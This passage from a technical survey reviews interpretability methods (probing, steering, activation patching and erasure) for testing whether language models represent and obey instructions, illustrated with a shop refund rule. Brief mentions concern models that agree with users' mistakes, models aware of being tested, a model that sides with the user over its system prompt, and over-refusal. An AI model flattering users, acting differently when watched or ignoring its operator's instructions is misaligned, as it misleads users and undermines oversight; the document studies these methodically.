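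Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for the source may have removed genuine signal. They suggest regressing out only the option count and reply length, but it would still be unclear whether the remaining signal was genuine, because vocabulary and subject would still identify the benchmark. Their probe separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, although both have four options.

One of their supporting figures also looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of answer options identified the type of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy, and say this confirms that the option count is easy to exploit. But αNLI questions have two options and the others four, so a classifier that knows the count should get all 250 αNLI questions right and, by always guessing the same type for the rest, 250 of the other 500, for an accuracy of 66.7%. A classifier would score 33.3% if it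 learned nothing, perhaps because the count had the same value for every question. The error doesn't affect the main result, since the source already determines the option count.

Their separate analysis of the model's written reasoning is more informative. They assigned each text to the type whose description it most resembled. This matched the intended type in 42.5% of cases, which they interpreted as close to the chance rate of 33.3%. With 750 texts, the standard error at chance is 1.7 percentage points, so the match is weak but about five standard errors above chance. The match could still come from the subject of the questions instead of how the model reasoned.

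### When adjustment can work

Statistical adjustment works only if the confound varies within each class. For example, if the word "refund" is a confound in classifying refund requests, the data must include enough refund requests without the word, and enough other messages with it, to allow a comparison.

| Confound and label | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Every combination is common | Stratify, reweight or use conditional probing |
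| Some combinations are rare | Write more prompts for those combinations |
| They always coincide | Collect new data in which they differ |
| The confound is part of the label or an effect of it | Leave it in and narrow the claim |

When some combinations are rare, new prompts help most if they belong to those combinations. The 1,000 refund prompts above had an effective size of 360. Adding 400 more from the same source would raise it to 504, while writing 200 for each of the two rare combinations would raise it to 1,286.

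When the confound and the label always coincide, more data of the same kind cannot separate them. If all refund requests come through a web form and all other messages come through chat, even a million messages have an effective sample size of zero for distinguishing request type from layout, so the researcher has to put both kinds of message into both layouts. For types of reasoning, someone would have to write deductive, inductive and abductive questions about the same passages, with the same number of options. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks of this kind.

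Reply length can predict the label without being a confound, a case that is covered by the last row of the table and is easy to overlook. If a rule limits answers to three sentences, complying means writing short replies, so adjusting for reply length would remove most of what a probe could detect. Reply length in the reasoning study may have been a similar case, since a model that reasoned differently about deduction might also write more or less about it.

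## Steering and patching: does the direction change what the model does?

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the reply changes. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes, and patching copies an activation from one run into another.

### Adding a direction

Suppose the shop's researcher has trained a probe for whether the refund rule applies. The researcher scales the probe's weights to a vector v of length 1, picks a layer, and replaces the activation h at that layer with

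h′ = h + αv

The later layers then process h′ as usual. The number α sets the strength, or dose. A variant replaces h with h + (T − v · h)v, which sets every activation's component along v to T. Stolfo and colleagues used this variant for format instructions and set T to the average component for prompts that contain the instruction.

If the reply changes, v may still have nothing to do with the rule. Stolfo and colleagues' vector for conciseness cut a film plot from 15 sentences to 1 as they raised the dose, although the prompt set no length limit. As with the difficulty direction, steering on prompts without the rule would expose this. Prompts that contain the rule but fall outside it also separate a direction for applicability from one for obedience:

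| Prompt | Direction for "the rule applies" | Direction for "obey the rule" | Direction for short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule present, late refund | little change | shorter | shorter |
| Rule present, shoe sizes | shorter | no change | shorter |
| No rule, late refund | no change | no change | shorter |

A direction can also separate prompts well but make the model less likely to follow the instruction. Stolfo and colleagues compared prompts with and without a ban on a particular word. Adding the resulting vector made the model more likely to use the banned word. They got the intended effect by subtracting the vector for an instruction to *include* the word.

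### Random directions and equal doses

Steering with any large enough vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance can look like the intended effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. The directions taken from the probe had much larger effects, but the study compared them with only one random direction, which is weak evidence about random directions in general. If a researcher tests N random directions and none has as large an effect as the probe direction, the p-value is 1/(N + 1), the smallest possible, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions.

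Researchers usually give the random vectors the same length as the real one. But a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal length may disturb it by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead adjusted the strength of each direction until it had the same effect on unrelated prompts. They measured that effect as

κ = average of Σₜ P(t) ln [P(t) / P′(t)]

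where P and P′ are the probabilities of the next token before and after steering. They then tested a direction meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes. It moved the model's preference between two answers by 4.23, and they compared it with three sets of 320 directions:

| Comparison directions | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Stronger than the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
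| Random, within the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Built from the real pairs of prompts, with signs flipped at random | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the real direction, so outperforming it is weak evidence that the real direction is meaningful. The sign-flipped directions have the opposite weakness, because some of them closely resemble the real one. A quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and the four that outperformed it were all above 0.80. The real direction's failure to clearly outperform them therefore does not prove that it is meaningless. The same caution may apply to the scrambled directions in Noël's study of test awareness, because the study's score ignored which class came out higher, so even a reversed copy of the real direction would have scored well.

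### Which of two instructions wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B, the model that usually sided with the user against the system prompt. They tested each of the 41 conflicts with either constraint in the system prompt, and used a program to check which of the two each reply satisfied. With 50 tasks and five styles of wording for each side, that makes 102,500 conflict prompts per model.

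All eight models complied at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so the constraints themselves were not hard. In conflicts, the models followed the system prompt between 10% (Llama) and 96% of the time. Llama followed an instruction 29 percentage points less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message, followed by the conflicting instruction.

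The probe's 17-point lead over the metadata baseline (0.97 against 0.80) may be too large, because the baseline only adds up the effects of the conditions:

log-odds = a(conflict) + b(system style) + c(user style) + d(way round)

The baseline uses the same d for all 41 conflicts. Suppose the model always prefers plain English to JSON and bulleted lists to numbered ones, and the benchmark lists JSON first in one pair and bullets first in the other. When the first-listed option is in the system prompt, the user wins the JSON conflict and the system wins the list conflict. Swapping the options reverses both results. No single d fits both conflicts, so the baseline does no better than chance on them. A baseline with two entries per conflict, one for each placement of the options, would predict all of these results correctly. Testing against that baseline, with all 82 entries, would show how much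 of the lead remains.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also found that probes on two other models transferred poorly between categories of constraint, such as formatting and tone. When they trained on one category and tested on another, balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for GPT-OSS-20B. Within a category it averaged 0.68 and 0.65, compared with peaks of 0.95 and 0.93 on all the conflicts together. Smaller training sets could explain some of the drop, but we would also expect it if the pooled probes relied heavily on which conflict was present.

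### The best probe was a poor lever

Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama on four of the conflicts, both ways round, with 96 replies for each of the eight cases. They trained one probe per conflict at layer 12, averaged the four, and scaled the result to length 1. The rate at which the model followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 without steering to 0.395 at α = 5, 0.456 at α = 6 and 0.530 at α = 7, then levelled off. By α = 10 the text had become badly repetitive. Steering with any one of the four probes alone gave a rate of no more than 0.26 at α = 5.

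The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. It came from a method that computes

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for the two outcomes and Σ describes how much activations vary within each outcome. Dividing by the variation makes for a good classifier, but it may also explain the poor steering. Suppose one feature differs by 4 between the outcomes and has a standard deviation of 2, while another differs by 0.4 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are 4/4 = 1 and 0.4/0.01 = 40. The direction then consists almost entirely of the second feature, which barely changes in normal use, and a large push along it takes the activation far outside its usual range.

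*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked. Choosing the steering direction by probe accuracy is therefore a mistake, and if steering with the most accurate probe's direction fails, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

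The programs that check compliance give meaningless results on broken text. In one setting, the measured rate was 0.276 although 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore counted only intact replies:

rate = intact replies that follow the system prompt / all intact replies

Excluding broken replies helps, but if 98.3% of the 768 replies at a setting are broken, only about 13 are left to count, and those probably come from the easiest prompts. A study should report the share of intact replies next to the rate. The filter also misses subtler damage. One steered reply avoided the banned past tense by switching to the future ("You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money"), and the program accepted it as present tense.

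Balp-Straffon and colleagues do not report steering with random directions. Their shuffled labels are a control for the probes, not for steering. Steering with the four single-conflict probes is a partial substitute, since it had much less effect at the same dose, but nobody knows what effect twenty random directions would have had.

### Who asked, or what they asked for

The comparison with random directions matters because steering could greatly raise the rate of following the system prompt just by making the model ignore who gave which instruction. Suppose the steered model answers in JSON with probability p, regardless of who requests it. It then follows the system prompt with probability p when the system prompt specifies JSON and at most 1 − p when it specifies plain English, for an average of at most 0.5. Llama started at 0.132 because it usually followed the user's instruction, so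 ignoring the roles could by itself raise its rate most of the way to 0.530.

The separate cases are more informative than the average. These are the rates at α = 7:

| Conflict | System asks for | Rate | System asks for | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON or plain English | plain English | 0.85 | JSON | near zero |
| Past or present tense | present | 0.95 | past | near zero |
| Bulleted or numbered list | bullets | 0.97 | numbers | above 0.65 |
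| Opening with "Hello" or "Greetings" | "Greetings" | 0.67 | "Hello" | above 0.65 |

In the first two conflicts, the steered model behaved as though the direction meant "write plain English in the present tense". It followed the system prompt when the prompt required this, and rarely otherwise. The paper's opening illustration shows steering making the model produce valid JSON as the system prompt instructed, but this is one of the two cases that failed.

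The last two conflicts are better evidence, because the two rates add up to well over 1, which a preference for one kind of output could not cause. But the figures are slightly inconsistent. If six cases are above 0.65, including the four with exact values, the average over all eight should be at least 0.59, not 0.530. The filter may have removed more replies from the cases where steering worked. Even if the rates are right, the direction could favour whichever instruction comes first, since the system prompt always precedes the user's message. Steering on prompts with both instructions in the user's message would test this.

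Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, found the same pattern in the same model. Zeng's probes predicted which instruction would win with AUROCs above 0.89. Zeng then steered the model with the difference in average activation between conflicts settled by social cues, such as "most professionals do this", and conflicts between system and user, hoping to strengthen the system prompt. In one test, one instruction required the word "like" at least ten times and the other required it fewer than two times. Under strong steering, the model used the word 20 times when the system prompt required the higher count, and 339 times when it required the lower one.

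Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of role. However, one reply contained 339 repetitions because it had collapsed into a loop, so the vector may have raised the word count by breaking the text. A random vector of equal length also changed the replies, and the evidence consists of a handful of example prompts.

In multiple-choice tests, too, a direction that seems to capture an answer's meaning may only promote a fixed letter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from questions about whether behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with answers labelled A, B and C. With the original labels, steering raised the score of the intended answer relative to its rival by 4.63. They then kept the directions fixed and moved each label to a different answer. In one arrangement, steering still favoured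 the old letter by 3.00, while its effect on the intended answer was −0.33. The problem is common but not universal, since directions from another data set, about moral judgements of actions, mostly followed the meaning.

The shop's researcher can use this test by adding the same direction under both versions of the format rule. Under "JSON for refunds, otherwise prose", a direction for "the condition holds" should turn a prose answer about shoe sizes into JSON. Under the reversed rule, "prose for refunds, otherwise JSON", it should turn a JSON answer about shoe sizes into prose. A direction for JSON would push the answer towards JSON under both rules.

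### Copying an activation

Patching replaces an activation with one that the model itself produced, so there is no direction to choose. The researcher runs a donor prompt and saves its activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs a recipient prompt, puts the saved activation in the matching place, and lets the later layers continue. To measure how far the patch moves the reply from JSON towards prose, let m be the log-odds of a prose opening over a JSON one:

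effect = (m patched − m recipient) / (m goal − m recipient)

The target is an ordinary run in which the prompt asks for prose. An effect of 0 means the intervention changed nothing, and 1 means it switched the model's output completely to match the target. The first token can be misleading, so the researcher should also let the model write the whole reply and check that it is intact.

Patching needs controls similar to those for steering. Patching from a donor with the same condition and output as the recipient should change nothing. Adding a random vector of the same length as the difference between the two activations shows the effect of a disturbance of that size. For a dose curve, the researcher moves the recipient's activation h part of the way toward the donor's, using h + λ(h_donor − h) with λ between 0 and 1.

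*Patches of Nonlinearity* used patching to test whether a model stores an instruction in a form that can be moved to another prompt. The researchers gave OLMo-2 models an adjective with an instruction to state either its comparative or its antonym. The query was the same in both cases, so only the instruction determined the right answer. They saved the activation at the last token of the instruction, then ran the query with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction and replaced the filler's activation with the saved one.

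Patching moved the right answer up the model's ranking, measured by reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on). In the 1-billion-parameter model after its first round of instruction training, the best patches raised the score by 0.14 for antonyms and 0.08 for comparatives. Patching therefore transfers some information about the instruction that the model can use, but the gains are small. A linear probe also told the instructions apart with over 98% accuracy across 200 rewordings of each. This shows that the model encodes which task it has, but doesn't show whether it will comply.

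### When one layer is not enough

The main claim of *Patches of Nonlinearity* is that patching two layers together does more than the two separate patches combined:

effect(layers i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

Some of the results fit. In the base model, before instruction training, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the score on whether an animal can fly by 0.17. Neither layer alone was among the ten best patches, the weakest of which raised the score by 0.05, so their separate effects add up to at most 0.10. But for antonyms in the trained model, patching layer 3 alone raised the score by 0.14, and no pair of layers raised it more.

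The significance tests don't establish how general the effect is. For each combination of layers, the researchers recorded whether the inequality held in each of 100 examples. The reported test statistics are all −985 or lower, and testing a share of 0.5 against 50 gives −985. The researchers seem to have mixed up shares and percentages, which would make any result look overwhelmingly significant. The inequality also holds for ties, so a pair of layers passes even when the second layer adds nothing.

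If the model depends on information from two layers at once, patching either layer alone can have no effect, and a researcher who tests layers one by one would wrongly conclude that the model does not use that information. Even if this happens in only a few cases, the shop's researcher should also patch pairs or short runs of neighbouring layers.

However, wider patches can give misleading results. A patch that includes the last layer at the end of the prompt copies the donor's next-token probabilities, so the recipient begins its reply like the donor regardless of what the model represents about the rule.

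### A decisive patch for applicability

To distinguish applicability from format, the donor and recipient should produce the same output for opposite reasons. The eight-cell design already contains suitable prompts:

- Donor: "If the customer asks for a refund, answer in JSON; otherwise answer in prose," with the message "I need a refund for the bad translation." The condition holds, so the model answers in JSON.
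- Recipient: "If the customer asks for a refund, answer in prose; otherwise answer in JSON," with the message "I need a translation of the word refund." The condition fails, so the model again answers in JSON.

The researcher copies the activation at the end of the donor prompt into the end of the recipient prompt. Without the patch, the model answers both prompts in JSON. If the activation encodes the output format, the patched model still answers in JSON. If it encodes that the condition holds, the model switches to prose, because the recipient prompt's rule calls for prose when the condition holds. Copying the donor's answer cannot explain this switch, since that answer was also JSON.

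Something else can. The two rules also differ in their order, meaning which format goes with which outcome of the condition. If the patch carries only the donor's order, the recipient acts on "otherwise answer in prose". Its condition still fails, so it also switches to prose. Three more donors separate the explanations. The last three columns show what the recipient would do if the patch carried only the condition, only the order or only the format:

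| Donor's condition | Donor's rule when the condition holds | Donor's reply | Condition | Order | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds | JSON | JSON | prose | prose | JSON |
| holds | prose | prose | prose | JSON | prose |
| fails | JSON | prose | JSON | prose | prose |
| fails | prose | JSON | JSON | JSON | JSON |

A patch for applicability therefore produces prose in the first two rows and JSON in the last two. If the last row produces prose, the patch is disrupting the model. If all four rows produce JSON, either the patch carries no usable information, the model has already computed its answer by that layer, or it gets the information from another token.

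The format pattern is harder to interpret, because a patch that carries both the condition and the order produces the same four answers. Together, the condition and the order determine the reply. An activation that shows the format pattern may therefore also contain the condition. The researcher can look for the applicability pattern at earlier layers, where Thavarasa and Sukumar found the condition for their rule about numbers.

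The donor and recipient above also contain different requests, so a patch that carried only "the customer wants a refund" would make the recipient apply its refund rule and switch to prose. A second donor avoids this by keeping the recipient's message and changing the rule to "If the customer asks for a translation, answer in JSON; otherwise answer in prose." The condition then holds in the donor, although the request is the same in both runs. A patch that carries only the request changes nothing, while a patch that carries applicability still produces prose. The second pair is not enough alone, because a patch that carries the rule's topic would also produce prose. Only a patch that produces prose with both pairs is good evidence for a general signal that the condition holds.

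### Dormant pathways

Copying a whole activation moves everything in it, including information about the topic and the coming words. To narrow this down, a researcher can patch a single direction v of length 1:

h patched = h recipient + (v · h donor − v · h recipient) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model never uses v in normal runs. Suppose direction d₁ differs by 10 between prompts where the refund condition holds and prompts where it fails, but no later layer responds to it. Direction d₂ never differs between these prompts, but it would make the model write prose if something moved it. Makelov and colleagues call d₁ disconnected and d₂ dormant. Now take the direction halfway between them:

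v = (d₁ + d₂) / √2

The donor and recipient differ by 10/√2 along v. Multiplying this difference by v gives 5d₁ + 5d₂, so the patch moves the activation by 5 along the dormant direction, and the model switches to prose. The patch activates a pathway that the refund condition never activates by itself. A probe could also decode the condition from v, because v has a component along d₁, so probing and patching would lead to the same wrong conclusion.

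Copying the whole activation reveals the problem, because it moves d₁ by the full 10 but leaves d₂ where it was, so the reply does not change. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a task about names in a sentence. Patching a learned direction inside one layer changed the model's preference between the names by 46.7% of the full amount, while patching the whole activation at the same place changed it by −8%.

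They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. Their example came from inside an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and the MLP's next step discards many directions. Most later parts of the model read from the residual stream, so fewer of its directions are disconnected from the output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition is so broad that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, and that the test would therefore reject directions the model uses. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

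The most recent contribution to this dispute gives a practical test that doesn't depend on who is right. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. For small changes, the effect of a patch is roughly g · Δ, where Δ is the difference between the donor and recipient activations and g is how strongly the output responds to each part of it. Splitting Δ into the part along v and the rest gives

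effect(whole) ≈ effect(part along v) + effect(rest)

If the whole patch has an effect of 1 and the part along v has an effect of 3, the rest must contribute about −2. The direction leaves out something that normally counteracts its effect, and it need not be a purer version of the concept. On a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B so that patching along it would change the answer. At the last activation before the output, this patch moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of the whole patch rather than to maximize the effect.

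For the refund rule, the researcher should therefore patch the whole activation first and use its effect as the reference. If the whole patch makes the recipient switch to prose and the probe's direction accounts for much of that effect, the direction probably carries something the model uses. If the direction causes the switch but the whole patch does not, the researcher may have found a way to control the reply without finding how the model decides that the rule applies.

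## Erasure: does the model need what the probe reads?

Patching swaps one activation for another. Erasure removes what the probe detects and measures how well the model manages without it. In the most common version, the researcher scales the probe's weights to a vector w of length 1 and deletes that direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The later layers then continue from h′. Researchers tend to conclude that the model needs the information if performance falls sharply, and that it doesn't if performance barely falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place.

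### Two copies of the same information

Suppose an activation h = (y, y) contains two copies of y, which records whether the refund rule applies, and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the altered activations can recover y exactly from the second number. If the later layers use the first number, the model's performance collapses even though the activation still contains y. If they use the second, performance stays the same even if the model depends entirely on y.

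If the two copies were identical, an ordinary probe would probably weight them equally, and deleting its direction would remove both. Real copies differ in noise. If the first number has a standard deviation of 0.1 around y and the second 0.5, the best linear classifier weights each by the inverse of its variance, which gives 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.25 = 4. Deleting that direction removes nearly all of the first number but almost none of the second, and the second still predicts y with about 83% accuracy.

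Jiang tested this on small models trained to track a running state. Each model tracked parity (whether the number of 1s so far is odd), the combined result of a series of permutations of three objects, or how deeply brackets were nested. Five architectures were each trained four times on each task, giving 60 models. After Jiang deleted one direction and trained a new probe, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of the models.

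Deleting the probe's direction reduced the models' performance on parity and permutations by only 0 to 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the models didn't use the information. An appendix gives larger losses on parity for two architectures, 19% and 32%, and doesn't explain the difference. The result for refitted probes holds whichever figures are right.

Deleting a probe's direction doesn't always test whether the model needs the information the probe reads. Researchers often rescale activations before training a probe so that every dimension has the same spread. To convert the probe's weights back to the original scale, they divide each weight by its dimension's original spread, which favours dimensions that hardly vary. In one pretrained model, Jiang found that activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so deleting it removed almost nothing.

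### Deleting until no probe succeeds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a more thorough method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Delete the probe's direction from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better on held-out data than always guessing the most common label.

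Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so after k rounds the result is

h′ = h − Σᵢ (wᵢ · h)wᵢ, for i from 1 to k

With more than two classes, each round can delete several directions. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors in 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%, but a small neural network still predicted gender with 85% accuracy.

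Amnesic probing adds a test of behaviour. The researcher erases a property from the model's activations, lets the model continue, and measures how well it does its usual task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. BERT's word prediction accuracy was 94% before any erasure. It stayed at 94% when they erased information about where phrases began, though a linear probe could read this information with 85% accuracy. Erasing a word's part of speech lowered word prediction accuracy to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech directions.

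Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final step. If the model had lost only the erased property, this should restore its performance. It did for part of speech, but after grammatical relations were erased, accuracy recovered only to 74%. That erasure deleted 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so it unsurprisingly removed other information too.

### What erasure cost Jiang's models

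Jiang used the same method and reported each model's relative loss. This is the normalized drop that Rocchetti and Ferrara calculated for probes, applied to the model's own accuracy and with each task's own chance level:

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and permutations, the relative loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. For random subspaces of the same dimension, it was at most 0.039. The information now seemed essential, although it had looked unimportant when Jiang deleted one direction.

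The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures, because Jiang stopped after 100 of the 128 directions in each layer. The probe reached chance in every training run in only three of the ten combinations. The table shows those three and one of the others. Mamba, Mamba-2 and LSTM are architectures that carry a running state forward instead of using attention.

| Task and architecture | New probe after erasure | Chance | Relative loss | Random subspace |
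|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.965 | 0.000 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the model needed the information in linear form. The LSTM lost nearly all its performance while a new probe could still detect parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's own argument, a loss like that shows only that the model used some of the deleted directions, not that it needed the information. The Mamba result is an average over training runs that differed widely. In one run, 23 deletions brought the probe to chance but the model's performance didn't drop, so the model must have had the information in another form or worked it out elsewhere.

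Bracket depth was harder to test because deleting even 100 random directions caused relative losses of 0.31 to 0.64. With 32 directions deleted, the transformer's relative loss was 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions.

Jiang also tested two pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. Erasure lowered their parity scores by 0.89 and 0.71, while erasing random subspaces lowered them by at most 0.024. But across parity and bracket depth, only 4 of 16 erasures reached chance within 256 deletions. Nobody knows how well the method would work on a model large enough to handle a shop's customer service.

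### Fewer deletions, smaller losses

Iterative projection deletes far more than it has to. As with Sahoo and colleagues' types of reasoning, a linear probe has nothing to learn once every class has the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the reverse also holds: if the averages differ, some linear classifier can beat a constant guess. For a yes/no label, the researcher therefore has to remove only the difference between two averages. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages for prompts where the rule applies and where it doesn't, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance of the activations, the smallest edit that achieves this is

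h′ = h − δ [v · (h − μ)] / (v · δ), where v = Σ⁻¹δ

The edit uses the vector v to measure how strongly an activation shows the label, then moves the activation along δ by the matching amount. In the example with two copies, δ is (1, 1), so one edit removes both copies.

This doesn't make the common test valid, because the probe's direction can be very different from δ. In a small model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the probe direction for refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the difference in averages. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows that the choice of directions to remove matters. After 32 rounds of iterative projection, new probes for whether a model's answer was correct still had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.75 in five models. A method that searches for the best direction to remove brought all five to about 0.50.

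The erasure method also affects how important a property appears to be. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiments with three erasure methods. Word prediction was 94.1% accurate before erasure.

| Erased property | Method | Deletions | Accuracy after erasure | After random deletions |
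|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | Iterative projection | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical relations | Differences in averages | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical relations | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech | Iterative projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Part of speech | Differences in averages | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Erasing grammatical relations from BERT by iterative projection caused a huge loss in performance, but random deletions did even more damage, so the loss was no evidence that BERT used those relations. Gentler methods did show an effect, but a much smaller one. For part of speech, the estimated loss ranged from 4 to 21 percentage points.

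*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC can detect a difference between two classes even when their average scores are equal. Suppose a probe gives every negative case a score of 0 and the positive cases scores of 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, but the positive case scores higher in two-thirds of the positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. An AUROC somewhat above 0.5 from a refitted probe therefore doesn't always mean that the researcher made a mistake in the erasure.

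### Erasing the confound along with the label

Erasing what a probe reads also erases any confounding features the probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use such features even when the intended feature alone would give a perfect score. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the refund rule applies and −1 when it doesn't, and another is 1 when the reply will be in JSON and −1 when it will be in prose. In ordinary data the two agree, so the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If a classifier uses only the first number, each point is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Using both equally increases the distance to √2, and standard training favours the larger distance.

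Deleting this direction turns both activations into (0, 0). A model that used only the format number would now fail, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it needed applicability. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, iterative projection removed more of the features needed for the main task as those features became more correlated with the erased property, until the model did no better than chance.

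The eight-cell design prevents this error. It adds the activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the widest gap lies along the first number alone. The difference in averages does too, so LEACE would leave the format intact. Researchers should therefore fit the erasure on balanced prompts, even if they want to measure its effect on real customer messages.

Erasing information across a whole data set can still leave it detectable within parts of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender might be undetectable across all professions but still detectable among nurses. In the shop example, suppose a number is 1 when the refund rule applies and −1 when it doesn't, and the signs are reversed for the translation rule. The number averages 0 for both labels, so a linear erasure over both rules would leave it in place, although it predicts the label perfectly within each rule. The researcher should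 refit the probe for each rule separately.

### From grammar to instructions

Erasure studies have mostly dealt with grammar, and none seems to have tested a representation of whether an instruction applies. Recent work on refusal suggests that deleting one direction would rarely be enough to erase such a representation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and parts of the refusal signal remained after deletion. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones, so deleting a few directions may miss the relevant ones. Instruction types could differ in the same way, which would be consistent with compliance probes failing on unseen types.

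*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to an adherence test. They told models to play a user who likes or dislikes risk, and found that this also changed the simulated user's choice of phone-case colour. They then tried to erase the effect on colour while keeping the effect on risky decisions. When the model rated options on a seven-point scale, deleting four directions removed the effect on colour but also most of the effect on risky decisions.

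Ren and colleagues then adjusted the four directions to be perpendicular to the intended effect. Deleting them removed 56 to 86% of the unwanted shift in the ratings and kept 86 to 99% of the intended response. Deleting random subspaces changed neither. But when the model had to choose between two options, deleting the adjusted directions removed only 13 to 31% of the unwanted shift. An erasure that works for one form of answer may therefore fail for another, so the shop's researcher should test it on the replies customers would get.

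### Checking an erasure for the refund rule

Suppose the shop's researcher erases a signal thought to represent applicability, and the model stops keeping its refund answers to three sentences. The erasure may have removed applicability, but it may also have removed a general tendency towards short replies, information about what the customer wants, or the ability to write coherent text.

The researcher should first confirm that the erasure worked by training a new probe on the altered activations and scoring it on held-out prompts. The score has to count each label separately. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that, after most of its erasures, a new probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences. This doesn't show that the erasure was complete, because a probe that got half of all words right would label every word in a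 ten-word sentence correctly only about 0.1% of the time.

A probe trained before erasure is no substitute for a new one trained afterwards. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used fixed probes to measure how thoroughly iterative projection removed whether a subject was singular or plural. The projection scored 0.33, where 1 is complete removal. Moving the activation to the opposite value, so that "singular" became "plural", scored 1.00. However, removal scores 1 on their measure only when the probe's probability is exactly 50% for every sentence. If the probe made confident guesses and was right half the time, the removal would score near 0, even though the probe had no information left to use.

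Canby and colleagues also object, more basically, that an erased activation may not correspond to any real input. A subject is either singular or plural, and a customer's message either meets the rule's condition or doesn't. The shop's researcher can partly avoid this problem by replacing μ with μ₀ in the LEACE formula, which gives both classes the average activation of prompts where the rule doesn't apply. This hides the label from linear probes just as well, and it gives the researcher a clear prediction to test, that replies should change where the rule applies and nowhere else.

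The table shows what a selective and an unselective erasure might look like. All the numbers are invented.

| Measure | Before | Selective erasure | Unselective erasure | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe's AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| At most three sentences: rule present, late refund | 90% | 35% | 35% | 89% |
| At most three sentences: rule present, shoe sizes | 30% | 30% | 12% | 30% |
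| At most three sentences: no rule, late refund | 32% | 32% | 13% | 32% |
| Refund settled correctly, no rule | 85% | 84% | 60% | 85% |
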